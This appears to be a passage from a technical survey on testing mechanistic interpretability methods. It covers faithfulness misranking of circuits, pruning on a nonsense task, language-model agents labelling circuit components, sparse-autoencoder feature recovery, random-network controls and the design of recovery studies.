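The benchmark's other track tests whether methods can find where a network represents a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Distributed alignment search did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. The variables come from hypotheses about how the models work, so a failure is hard to interpret. For example, no method located the carried 1 in the language model Gemma 2 better than chance, either because the methods missed it or because the model adds numbers in some other way.

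### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A discovery method can fail because it never finds a good circuit, or because it finds one but rejects it when a worse one scores higher. Geng and colleagues studied the second kind of failure by comparing circuits of the same size.

Geng and colleagues used 14 tasks. Ten came from InterpBench, so their networks had planted circuits. The other four were language-model tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits: the Mary-and-John sentences, choosing a later year, writing an acronym and completing the documentation of a Python function. They call the planted or published circuit for each task the reference.

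For each circuit S, they calculated two quantities:

- F(S), the faithfulness score, is the negative Kullback-Leibler divergence described earlier, averaged over 100 prompts.
- Q(S), the behavioural standard, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit agrees with the intact network. When calculating Q, they always filled in the signals outside the circuit from other prompts, which they call resampling. (For the task about years, they instead counted how often the circuit chose a later year.)

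If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited the reference circuits directly instead of running a discovery method. From each reference, they removed between one component and 75 percent of the components, then added the same number from outside it. Under resampling, ranking by faithfulness put between 0.7 and 16.3 percent of the pairs of edited circuits in the wrong order, depending on the task. When they replaced the outside signals with zeros for F but left Q unchanged, the rate for the task about years rose from 4.4 to 53.4 percent. In those misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

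They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, which produced 1,680 circuits. The table shows the share of circuit pairs from the same method that were misranked on the four language-model tasks.

| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

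Under resampling, rates on the InterpBench networks were lower for three of the methods, at 2.5 to 8.4 percent, and were 16.2 percent for subnetwork probing. Two other faithfulness measures gave similar results on the language-model tasks, so the problem is not specific to the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Most of these mistakes were small. In the misranked pairs from the language-model tasks under resampling, the median difference in Q was 0.67 percentage points, and the difference reached 5 points in only 36 of 959 pairs. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so in a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is a difference of two answers out of 300. Many of these pairs were practically tied, and a new set of prompts might have reversed their order. The mistakes under zero ablation are harder to dismiss, because 506 of 2,192 misranked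 pairs differed by at least 5 points.

### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues blame the side effect of ablation mentioned earlier, which they call context distortion. A circuit may score well because it happens to work with the replacement signals.

To test this, they chose 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and that differed in Q by at least half a percentage point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the original signals on some of the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, ranging in size from 80 percent of the available groups of connections down to 5 percent. A selection counted only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

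This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups, typically 17 connections, was enough. Ablation therefore affects which circuit ranks higher, even when the replacement signals come from real prompts.

The figure of 96 probably overstates how much of the problem is due to context distortion. With 50 attempts per pair, some selections may succeed only because the two faithfulness scores were so close that almost any change could reorder them. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct ranking. Restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, which is why Geng and colleagues offer restoration only as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

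### Better behaviour or the right structure

A circuit with a higher Q is not necessarily closer to the planted one. Geng and colleagues say that their results concern behaviour and do not establish which circuit is the real mechanism. Q also relies on its own ablation, so the same distortion may affect it.

There is evidence that Q responds to damage. The planted circuits agreed with their networks on 97 to 100 percent of answers, and agreement usually fell as the edits replaced more of the circuit. But in one task, agreement was still 90 percent after the edits had replaced three-quarters of the connections. The network for that task returns the last element of a sequence and fills the other positions with zeros. With nine positions to score, a circuit that output only zeros would be right about 89 percent of the time.

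Discovered circuits also outperformed the reference circuits. On the Python task, the published circuit agreed with the network on only 34 percent of answers, and three of the four methods found circuits that did better on average. EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat the planted circuit on average in all ten InterpBench tasks. Similarly, Avitan and Golan found cases where networks did worse than their rivals on data those same networks had generated.

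One reason is how Geng and colleagues matched circuit sizes. To make the planted circuits run properly in their tests, they had to keep every outgoing connection from every component. In one network, this increased the circuit from 30 connections to 587. A discovery method allowed the same number of connections can use the extra ones for whatever improves agreement.

Because Q is the standard, a comparison can count as a misranking even when faithfulness ranks the planted circuit higher. In the network that reverses a sequence, the circuit that Gupta and colleagues planted has a Q of 97.8 percent, while all 30 of EAP-IG's circuits score almost exactly 100. With zero ablation, the planted circuit scored better on faithfulness in all 30 comparisons, and each of these counts as a misranking. The headline rates of 13.2 to 24.4 percent do not have this problem, because they are based only on comparisons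 between discovered circuits. But they come from language models, where nobody can check which circuit is structurally closer to the truth.

A structural recovery test would compare each discovered circuit with the planted one, connection by connection:

precision = planted connections found / all connections reported

recall = planted connections found / all planted connections

Recall and precision are both necessary. In the network whose planted circuit grew from 30 connections to 587, a discovered circuit of 587 connections that included the original 30 would have a recall of 100 percent but a precision of only 5 percent. Researchers could then take two equal-sized circuits from the same InterpBench network and check whether faithfulness and Q are each higher for the one with more planted connections. The search has failed if none of a method's circuits overlaps much with the planted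 one, but if a good circuit is available and faithfulness ranks it below worse ones, the problem is the score.

Ordinary networks often contain several circuits that work equally well, so low overlap between a discovered circuit and the reference circuit can be hard to interpret. In InterpBench, low overlap is stronger evidence that the discovery method failed, because the strictness loss trained the components outside the planted circuit not to affect the answer.

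### Pruned circuits for a task the network never learned

Another way to test a method is to use it to look for a mechanism that the network is very unlikely to have. A 2026 replication of work on weight-sparse transformers included such a test. In the original work, published in 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, then pruned them to find the units needed for a narrow task. They reported that the resulting circuits were smaller and easier to understand than those from ordinary networks.

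The replication mostly confirmed that the circuits were smaller, and they looked interpretable. In one task, about ten units were enough to continue sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". The researcher then changed the right answers to nonsense, so that the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit, with about 30 units, that gave the required word a probability of more than 95 percent.

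Pruning in this study rewarded a circuit for doing the task and not for matching the intact network's output. Comparing the nonsense circuit's output with the network's would have exposed it immediately. Other failures were less obvious because the network really could do the task:

- In the original network, an attention head looked back from the last word to the name. In one pruned circuit the same head attended equally to every word. It still worked because the remaining units responded strongly only to names.
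- A unit that distinguished questions from statements in a pruned circuit did not do so in the original network.
- In sentences about two people, the right pronoun was the one that matched the first person. Every training sentence had one man and one woman, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked just as well. The original network was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences.

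In the last test, the researcher repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the training task. Some of these circuits behaved like the original network on the new sentences and others did the opposite, and their training scores did not predict which.

The circuits came from small networks, and the researcher replaced the removed units with zeros. Using average values instead might have given circuits that were more faithful but much larger, with about 100 units for choosing a pronoun. The results are evidence against this pruning method, but they leave open whether sparse weights make a network easier to understand. They also give a reason to distrust small size as evidence for a circuit, since pruning can shrink a circuit by changing what its units do.

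### Recovering what each component does

Knowing which components belong to a circuit does not explain what they do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can explain this. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, consists of 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components in total, each with a known role in the original program. The agent receives a circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It must give each component one of five labels, describe what the component does and work out the task of the whole circuit. In the network that counts "x", for example, the MLP layer is an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator". Khan and colleagues left out the Mary-and-John task because the agents might remember published explanations of it.

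Their agent system, HyVE, examines a component, proposes a role and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
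| Tasks identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

An agent could get 44 percent of the labels right by always answering "mapper", because 72 of the 163 components are mappers. The descriptions are a stricter test, and even the best model averaged only slightly more than half the available marks.

The agents had more trouble testing their hypotheses than forming them. In a sample of 17 components, the three strongest models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code usually ran, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis.

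Identifying the task is weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit, because the agent may be able to infer the task from the examples alone. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, GPT-5.4 still identified 60 percent of the tasks, down from 63 percent. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

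Finally, Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Nobody had planted this circuit, so they used their own interventions to work out the roles of its ten components. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions for the planted circuits, got only one right. Its errors often came from treating components that carried information about the answer, but had little effect on it, as if they helped to produce it.

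## Testing feature-finding methods on known features and random networks

Testing a circuit discovery method requires a whole network with a planted circuit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only activations, so researchers can generate activations from features they chose and check whether the SAE finds those features. They also do the reverse, checking whether an SAE appears to find features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

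### Activations built from known features

Most work on SAEs assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. It also assumes superposition, which means that the network has many more features than dimensions. This is possible because only a few features are active at a time. An activation is then a sparse sum:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is a list of n numbers, each f is a direction of length 1, and m is much larger than n. The strengths a are mostly zero. An SAE tries to reverse this. Its encoder turns x into a list of latents z, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up one learned direction d for each active latent to produce a reconstruction x̂. The classic training loss is the average over many activations of

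‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

where λ sets the penalty for using many latents. Several newer types limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activations from only the first part of its dictionary, which encourages it to put general features there.

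The loss does not mention the true features. Researchers hope that the learned directions will match them anyway, and with artificial data they can check:

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

This is the cosine similarity between a true feature and the nearest learned direction. It is 1 if the SAE found the feature exactly, but it is above 0 even if the SAE learned nothing. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 3,200 random directions has a similarity of about 0.35 to the feature.

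### Good reconstruction without the true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. Each was active with probability 0.00625, so an activation contained 20 features on average, each with a strength near 1. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents. Nobody knows the right values of these settings for a real network.

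BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a recovery above 0.8.

A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct activations without the right features. If the nearest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with an activation, subtracting its contribution removes about 12 percent of the activation's squared length. Subtracting the best direction for the remainder removes about 12 percent of what is left, and after 20 steps only about a tenth remains. A random dictionary could therefore explain about 90 percent of the variance if the encoder chose latents one at a time in this way. Ordinary encoders choose them all in one step and do worse.

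The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features from the same kind of data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions. Its success means that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three types failed because of how they learn.

In a more realistic version, some features were active about 6 percent of the time and others only about three times in a million. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent. With these probabilities, the most frequent 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature activity, so learning the rare ones reduces the loss only a little.

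### Autoencoders with random parts

For a real language model, nobody has a list of true features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had random parts, all trained on activations from Google's Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters. They made three kinds:

- In one, the decoder's directions were random and never changed.
- In another, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
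- In the last, the encoder's weights were random, and training could adjust only its thresholds and the decoder.

They used several standard scores, including the accuracy of a probe that predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a single latent. Another score measures whether causal edits to the latents change one fact without changing others. For example, if we give "Paris" some of the latent values of "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The table shows the results for BatchTopK.

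| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probe accuracy (0.5 is chance) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. Fully trained latents scored 0.90, and latents whose directions were kept near random scored 0.88.

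Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each score, but none of the three baselines does well on every score. In 30 comparisons across two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Each comparison had only three training runs per SAE, so some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real.

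The SAE whose directions were kept near their random starts could still have learned a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The random encoder is a better test of whether the scores require learned features. About 30 percent of its latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7, probably because, for almost any concept, some of the 73,728 random latents will respond to it by chance.

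On real activations, TopK SAEs with random parts also scored close to fully trained ones. The researchers infer that TopK's success on artificial data was an artifact of that simple setting. This does not follow, because scores that can't show that an SAE has found the true features also can't show that it has missed them.

### Features that depend on each other

The features in these artificial data were independent, but real features probably are not. A network's feature for golden retrievers should be active only when its feature for dogs is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created a larger benchmark with such dependencies. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them form 128 family trees. It generates each activation in four steps:

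1. Draw a random number for each feature, with correlations between them, and turn on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds.
2. Give each active feature a random strength.
3. Turn off every feature whose parent is off, keep at most one child of each parent, and scale the child's strength by its parent's.
4. Add up the active features, about 34 on average, plus a constant.

The recovery measure described earlier can overstate recovery, because several features may have the same nearest latent. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore pair latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and report the average similarity, which they call the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

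They also check whether each latent is active at the right times:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall work as they do for circuits, but here they compare when a latent is active with when its feature is active.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored badly on both MCC and F1. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one closest to the unexplained part of the activation, as in the calculation above. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. With more overlap, the encoder can approximate an activation with the wrong latents in more ways. Ranking SAEs by reconstruction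 would therefore favour the wrong type, much as ranking circuits by faithfulness can favour the wrong circuit.

Linear probes that the researchers trained on the correct labels had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear method can therefore read these features from the activations when it has labels to learn from.

Some of the SAEs' errors may come from their size. Each had 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there were features, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. An SAE with too few latents can reduce its loss by blending several features into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see this as part of the problem that better SAEs should solve. The benchmark also assumes that every feature is a direction, and its number of features and the strength of their correlations are guesses, so success on it would not guarantee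 success on a language model.

### Benchmarks that rank the right answer below the wrong ones

Researchers usually compare SAEs for language models with a collection of scores called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the artificial features to test these scores. It scored 35 SAEs (five types at seven levels of sparsity), plus three deliberately degraded SAEs and an "oracle" whose directions and activations were exactly those of the 4,096 most frequent features. A good score should rank the oracle first, the degraded SAEs last and the rest by how well they recovered the features.

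Three of the SAEBench scores have versions that work on artificial data:

- Sparse probing predicts a concept from a few latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important for recognising one class, such as one profession, and checks that classifiers for similar classes are not affected.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the latents associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

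Sparse probing with the usual 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.87 with MCC on concepts that the SAEs could be expected to represent. It distinguished poorly between good and mediocre SAEs, because almost all the SAEs scored above 99 percent accuracy on the simplest concepts, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Targeted probe perturbation scores had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC when the usual ten latents were removed. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse when 500 were removed. Even with ten removed, the oracle scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

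Chanin also degraded an SAE for Gemma 2. One version had its decoder directions shuffled, so each latent had another latent's direction. Another had random weights but the usual number of active latents.

| Score | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing with more datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
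| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling did not affect the first three scores because they depend only on when the latents are active. An SAE could therefore do very well on all three even if all its directions were wrong. The spurious correlation removal score dropped to zero for both degraded versions, so it can detect severe damage, but it is bad at ranking SAEs that work. A test that used only broken SAEs would not have shown this weakness. Without the random SAE's probe accuracy of 0.744 for comparison, a reader might think an SAE with that score was moderately good.

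The scores are even less reliable for distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction.

These results come mainly from one artificial model. In modified versions of that model, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These figures are very uncertain because each version had only five trained SAEs.

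### When recovery is possible

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically when an SAE can recover the true features. To keep the analysis tractable, it uses the same weights for the encoder and decoder and leaves out biases and the sparsity penalty.

One of their examples has three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third features mostly cancel. Suppose the SAE has learned all three directions perfectly. Its encoder takes the dot product of each direction with the activation, which gives 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2, and then sets the negative value to zero. The first feature now appears strongest, although the second was, and the third appears absent.

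No method could correct this from the activation alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. This is structural non-identifiability, like that of inverse temperature and reward sensitivity. This SAE would have a perfect MCC, so researchers should measure F1 as well as the similarity of directions.

The problem goes away if features are almost never active at the same time. Cui and colleagues proved that in this limit the true features are the unique best solution, apart from their order. The proof assumes that there are exactly as many latents as features and that no two directions have a positive overlap.

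Realistic data are far from this limit. In the first experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, each feature was inactive more than 99 percent of the time, but when a feature was active, about 19 others were active too. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.1, so 19 other features together shift the reading of a feature by about 0.1 × √19 ≈ 0.44, compared with its own strength of about 1. TopK still recovered nearly all the directions, so extreme sparsity guarantees recovery but is not necessary for it.

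### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Even without knowing the true features, researchers can train two SAEs on the same network and check whether they find the same ones. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will come to agree with one trained on all of it, as the amount of data grows, under four conditions:

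1. Both SAEs minimise the same loss.
2. Their average losses approach the loss over all possible data.
3. Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
4. All solutions with the lowest loss contain the same features, apart from their order.

The fourth condition is identifiability, and more data cannot make it true.

They then trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). After 5 million tokens, 2 percent of the features in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 had a strict match in the reference, and after 50 million, 29 percent did. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference's at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 50 million. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore have an SAE whose features were still changing.

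Training SAEs on more data may not make them agree fully. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 percent of their features. Later work, summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, suggests that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that reappear from run to run. An SAE may therefore reliably find a subspace in which the network represents something, but learn directions within it that depend on the random starting point. Claims about the subspace would then be safer than claims about an individual feature.

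A dictionary's size can also change what its latents mean, so a larger dictionary is not always a smaller one with extra features added. Suppose half of all dogs in the data are golden retrievers, and "dog" and "golden retriever" are perpendicular features with a strength of 1. With a single latent for both, the direction with the lowest reconstruction error lies 32 degrees from "dog" towards "golden retriever", so it matches neither. With two latents, only one of which can be active at a time, the SAE can reconstruct the data perfectly by learning "dog" and "dog plus golden retriever".

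Two SAEs can also agree and both be wrong. If two features usually occur together, separate runs may blend them in the same way.

### Methods applied to networks that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made random-network controls prominent. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most for a network's answer. Many methods calculate it from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. Adebayo and colleagues argued that any method for debugging a network should be sensitive to the network's weights. They replaced the weights with random ones, in all layers at once, progressively through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after.

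Some popular methods failed because their maps did not depend on the network's weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, gives guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as examples. It also describes a second test by the same researchers, which compares a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels.

The result of this control depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the right answer. Trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object and looked clearly different from a random network's. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version. If an image contains only one object, a map that just traces outlines will highlight that object regardless of the weights, which may explain why the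 original test was harder to pass.

SAEs have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found features that looked interpretable. Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE rather than the network, but a good score is possible in either case.

The features in a random transformer can be real. Even with random weights, a transformer given real text produces different activations for different words, so a latent that responds to one word can describe the activations correctly. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned this feature in training.

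*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses BERT, an early language model from Google, to demonstrate the problem. The researchers gave all its weights random values and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. They then tested whether the main components of each layer's activations correlated with the sentiment of the review. Some correlations were significant at the 5 percent level, but about one in twenty tests passes by chance, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them. A probe trained on the random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss because the words in a review indicate its sentiment, and some of that information remains in the activations even when the weights are random.

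### Comparing a result with random networks

The researchers therefore recommend comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on many random networks instead of with guessing. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. They applied this test to three probing tasks:

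- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better.
- For the location of places, they used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomised everything except its initial word vectors. A probe on the word vectors alone already predicted about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38 percent by the last layer, and the trained network's final layers did significantly better than that.

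The sentiment result means that this probe's accuracy is not evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though BERT may have done so.

A control with completely random weights tests whether the input, the architecture or the method's flexibility could produce the result without training. Keeping the trained word vectors, as in the test with places, shows what the later layers add. Randomising one block of layers tests whether the result depends on that block, and a partly trained network can show when in training the result appears. Because these controls rule out different explanations, researchers should report which one they used.

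*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test "a low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and a method can pass by responding to any of them. For example, it might detect which words are common while the researcher believes it has found how the network represents sentiment. The control also doesn't help researchers choose between rival explanations of the trained network, since all of them may do much better on that network than on random weights. The repetition model would pass a similar test, because it fits a reward learner's choices far better than it fits coin tosses.

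## How to run a recovery study on an interpretability method

An adapted form of model recovery can show whether a method identifies the right explanation among several rivals, which random-network controls cannot. Researchers build networks that each use one of the rival mechanisms, run the method on all of them, and count how often it reports the right one.

### The procedure

Suppose a team has a method for working out how a network adds hours on a 12-hour clock, and wants to use it on a network that nobody has explained. The team could test the method in seven steps:

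1. State the claim. "The method explains the network" is too vague to fail. "When the method reports the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers" could turn out to be false.
2. List rival mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. The clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm and a stored table of all 144 answers give the same output for every pair of numbers.
3. Build each mechanism into many networks, with different starting weights and in more than one way. Confirm with separate interventions that each network really uses it, and add some networks that use none of the listed mechanisms.
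4. Match the test networks to the target in size, noise and redundancy. If the target still gets most sums right after the team ablates its most important component, the test networks should have about as much backup.
5. Run the method unchanged, with the settings, number of prompts and stopping rule that the team will use on the target.
6. Score the structure of each explanation as well as its output. Faithfulness is not enough, because it can rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher, as Geng and colleagues found.
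7. Report failures by regime, meaning separately for each range of conditions, such as low and high redundancy.

Testing more networks makes the estimated error rates more precise. If a method is right about 90 percent of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 networks will usually be within 6 percentage points of that figure, but on 20 networks it may be off by 13.

### Which steps researchers already take

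Interpretability researchers already build many test networks. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. Each rule used between one and four of the ten facts in the input, such as the car's colour. For every combination of conditions, the study trained 20 copies with different rules, so no result depended on a single rule.

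An AI agent then saw ten of a network's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and wrote the rule it inferred. Zhong and colleagues scored how well this rule predicted further decisions and, separately, whether it named the right facts. The most useful tool was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected a decision. The table shows its results, in percent, for networks that had not learned to explain themselves.

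| Facts in the rule | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, with tool | F1 for the facts, no tool | F1 for the facts, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 34.0 | 56.7 |

The tool raised accuracy by only 4.7 percentage points on average. It helped the agent much more with finding the right facts, especially for complicated rules, though the agent still could not work out the exact thresholds in those rules. Scoring structure and reporting results by regime revealed this larger gain.

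Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, also reported errors by regime. They studied methods that label a neuron with the concept it responds to, and simulated one concept present in 5 percent of inputs and another present in 0.1 percent. When a method ranks concepts by AUROC, their bound on the error is proportional to

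1 / √(ρ(1 − ρ)n)

where ρ is the concept's frequency and n is the number of inputs. The rare concept therefore needs about 48 times as many inputs for the same guarantee.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that matching directions tests only part of a sparse autoencoder's structure, because the encoder determines whether a latent is ever active.

Matching the test networks to ordinary ones is less common. A network trained to show a chosen behaviour is called a model organism. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reviewed what 11 earlier projects had measured about theirs. All 11 measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported whether the network had kept its general knowledge, and none fully reported whether it could still hold an ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues did not check whether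 the projects had measured redundancy. InterpBench trains its networks to have little backup outside the planted circuit, which makes the right answer clearer but the networks less like ordinary ones.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard test networks to come in several versions with different random seeds, and notes that most test networks in use at the time met only some of its criteria.

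Even fewer tests include rival mechanisms for the same behaviour. InterpBench plants one circuit per task, and different rules in Pando lead to different decisions. Such tests measure whether a method can find a mechanism, but not whether it would have reported the same one if a rival had produced the behaviour. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions that differ between the rivals, including which quantities an intervention should leave unchanged. Few papers do this, and many do not even state the assumptions that rule out the rivals.

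### An invented example with three mechanisms

Suppose the team builds 100 networks for each of three mechanisms: the clock algorithm (A), the pizza algorithm (B), and the stored table (C). The numbers in this example are invented.

| True mechanism | Method reports A | Method reports B | Method reports C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The method seems best at recognising A, which it finds in 90 percent of the networks that use it. But it also reports A for 70 of the other 200 networks. If the three mechanisms are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a report of A is right:

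90 / (90 + 30 + 40) = 56 percent

A report of B would be right 80 percent of the time, and a report of C 77 percent.

Now suppose the team has reason to think that networks like the target seldom learn the clock algorithm, and gives A a prior probability of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each. A report of A is then right with probability

0.2 × 0.90 / (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.40) = 39 percent

After this report, A is about twice as probable as before but still more likely false than true. A paper that gave only the 90 percent figure would badly mislead its readers.

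The team could report a set of mechanisms instead of one. If the priors are equal and the method reports A, "A or C" would be right 81 percent of the time, so a team that wanted to be right at least 90 percent of the time would have to list all three mechanisms. Yan and colleagues do something similar for neurons, repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting a set of concepts with a stated probability that the set contains the right one.

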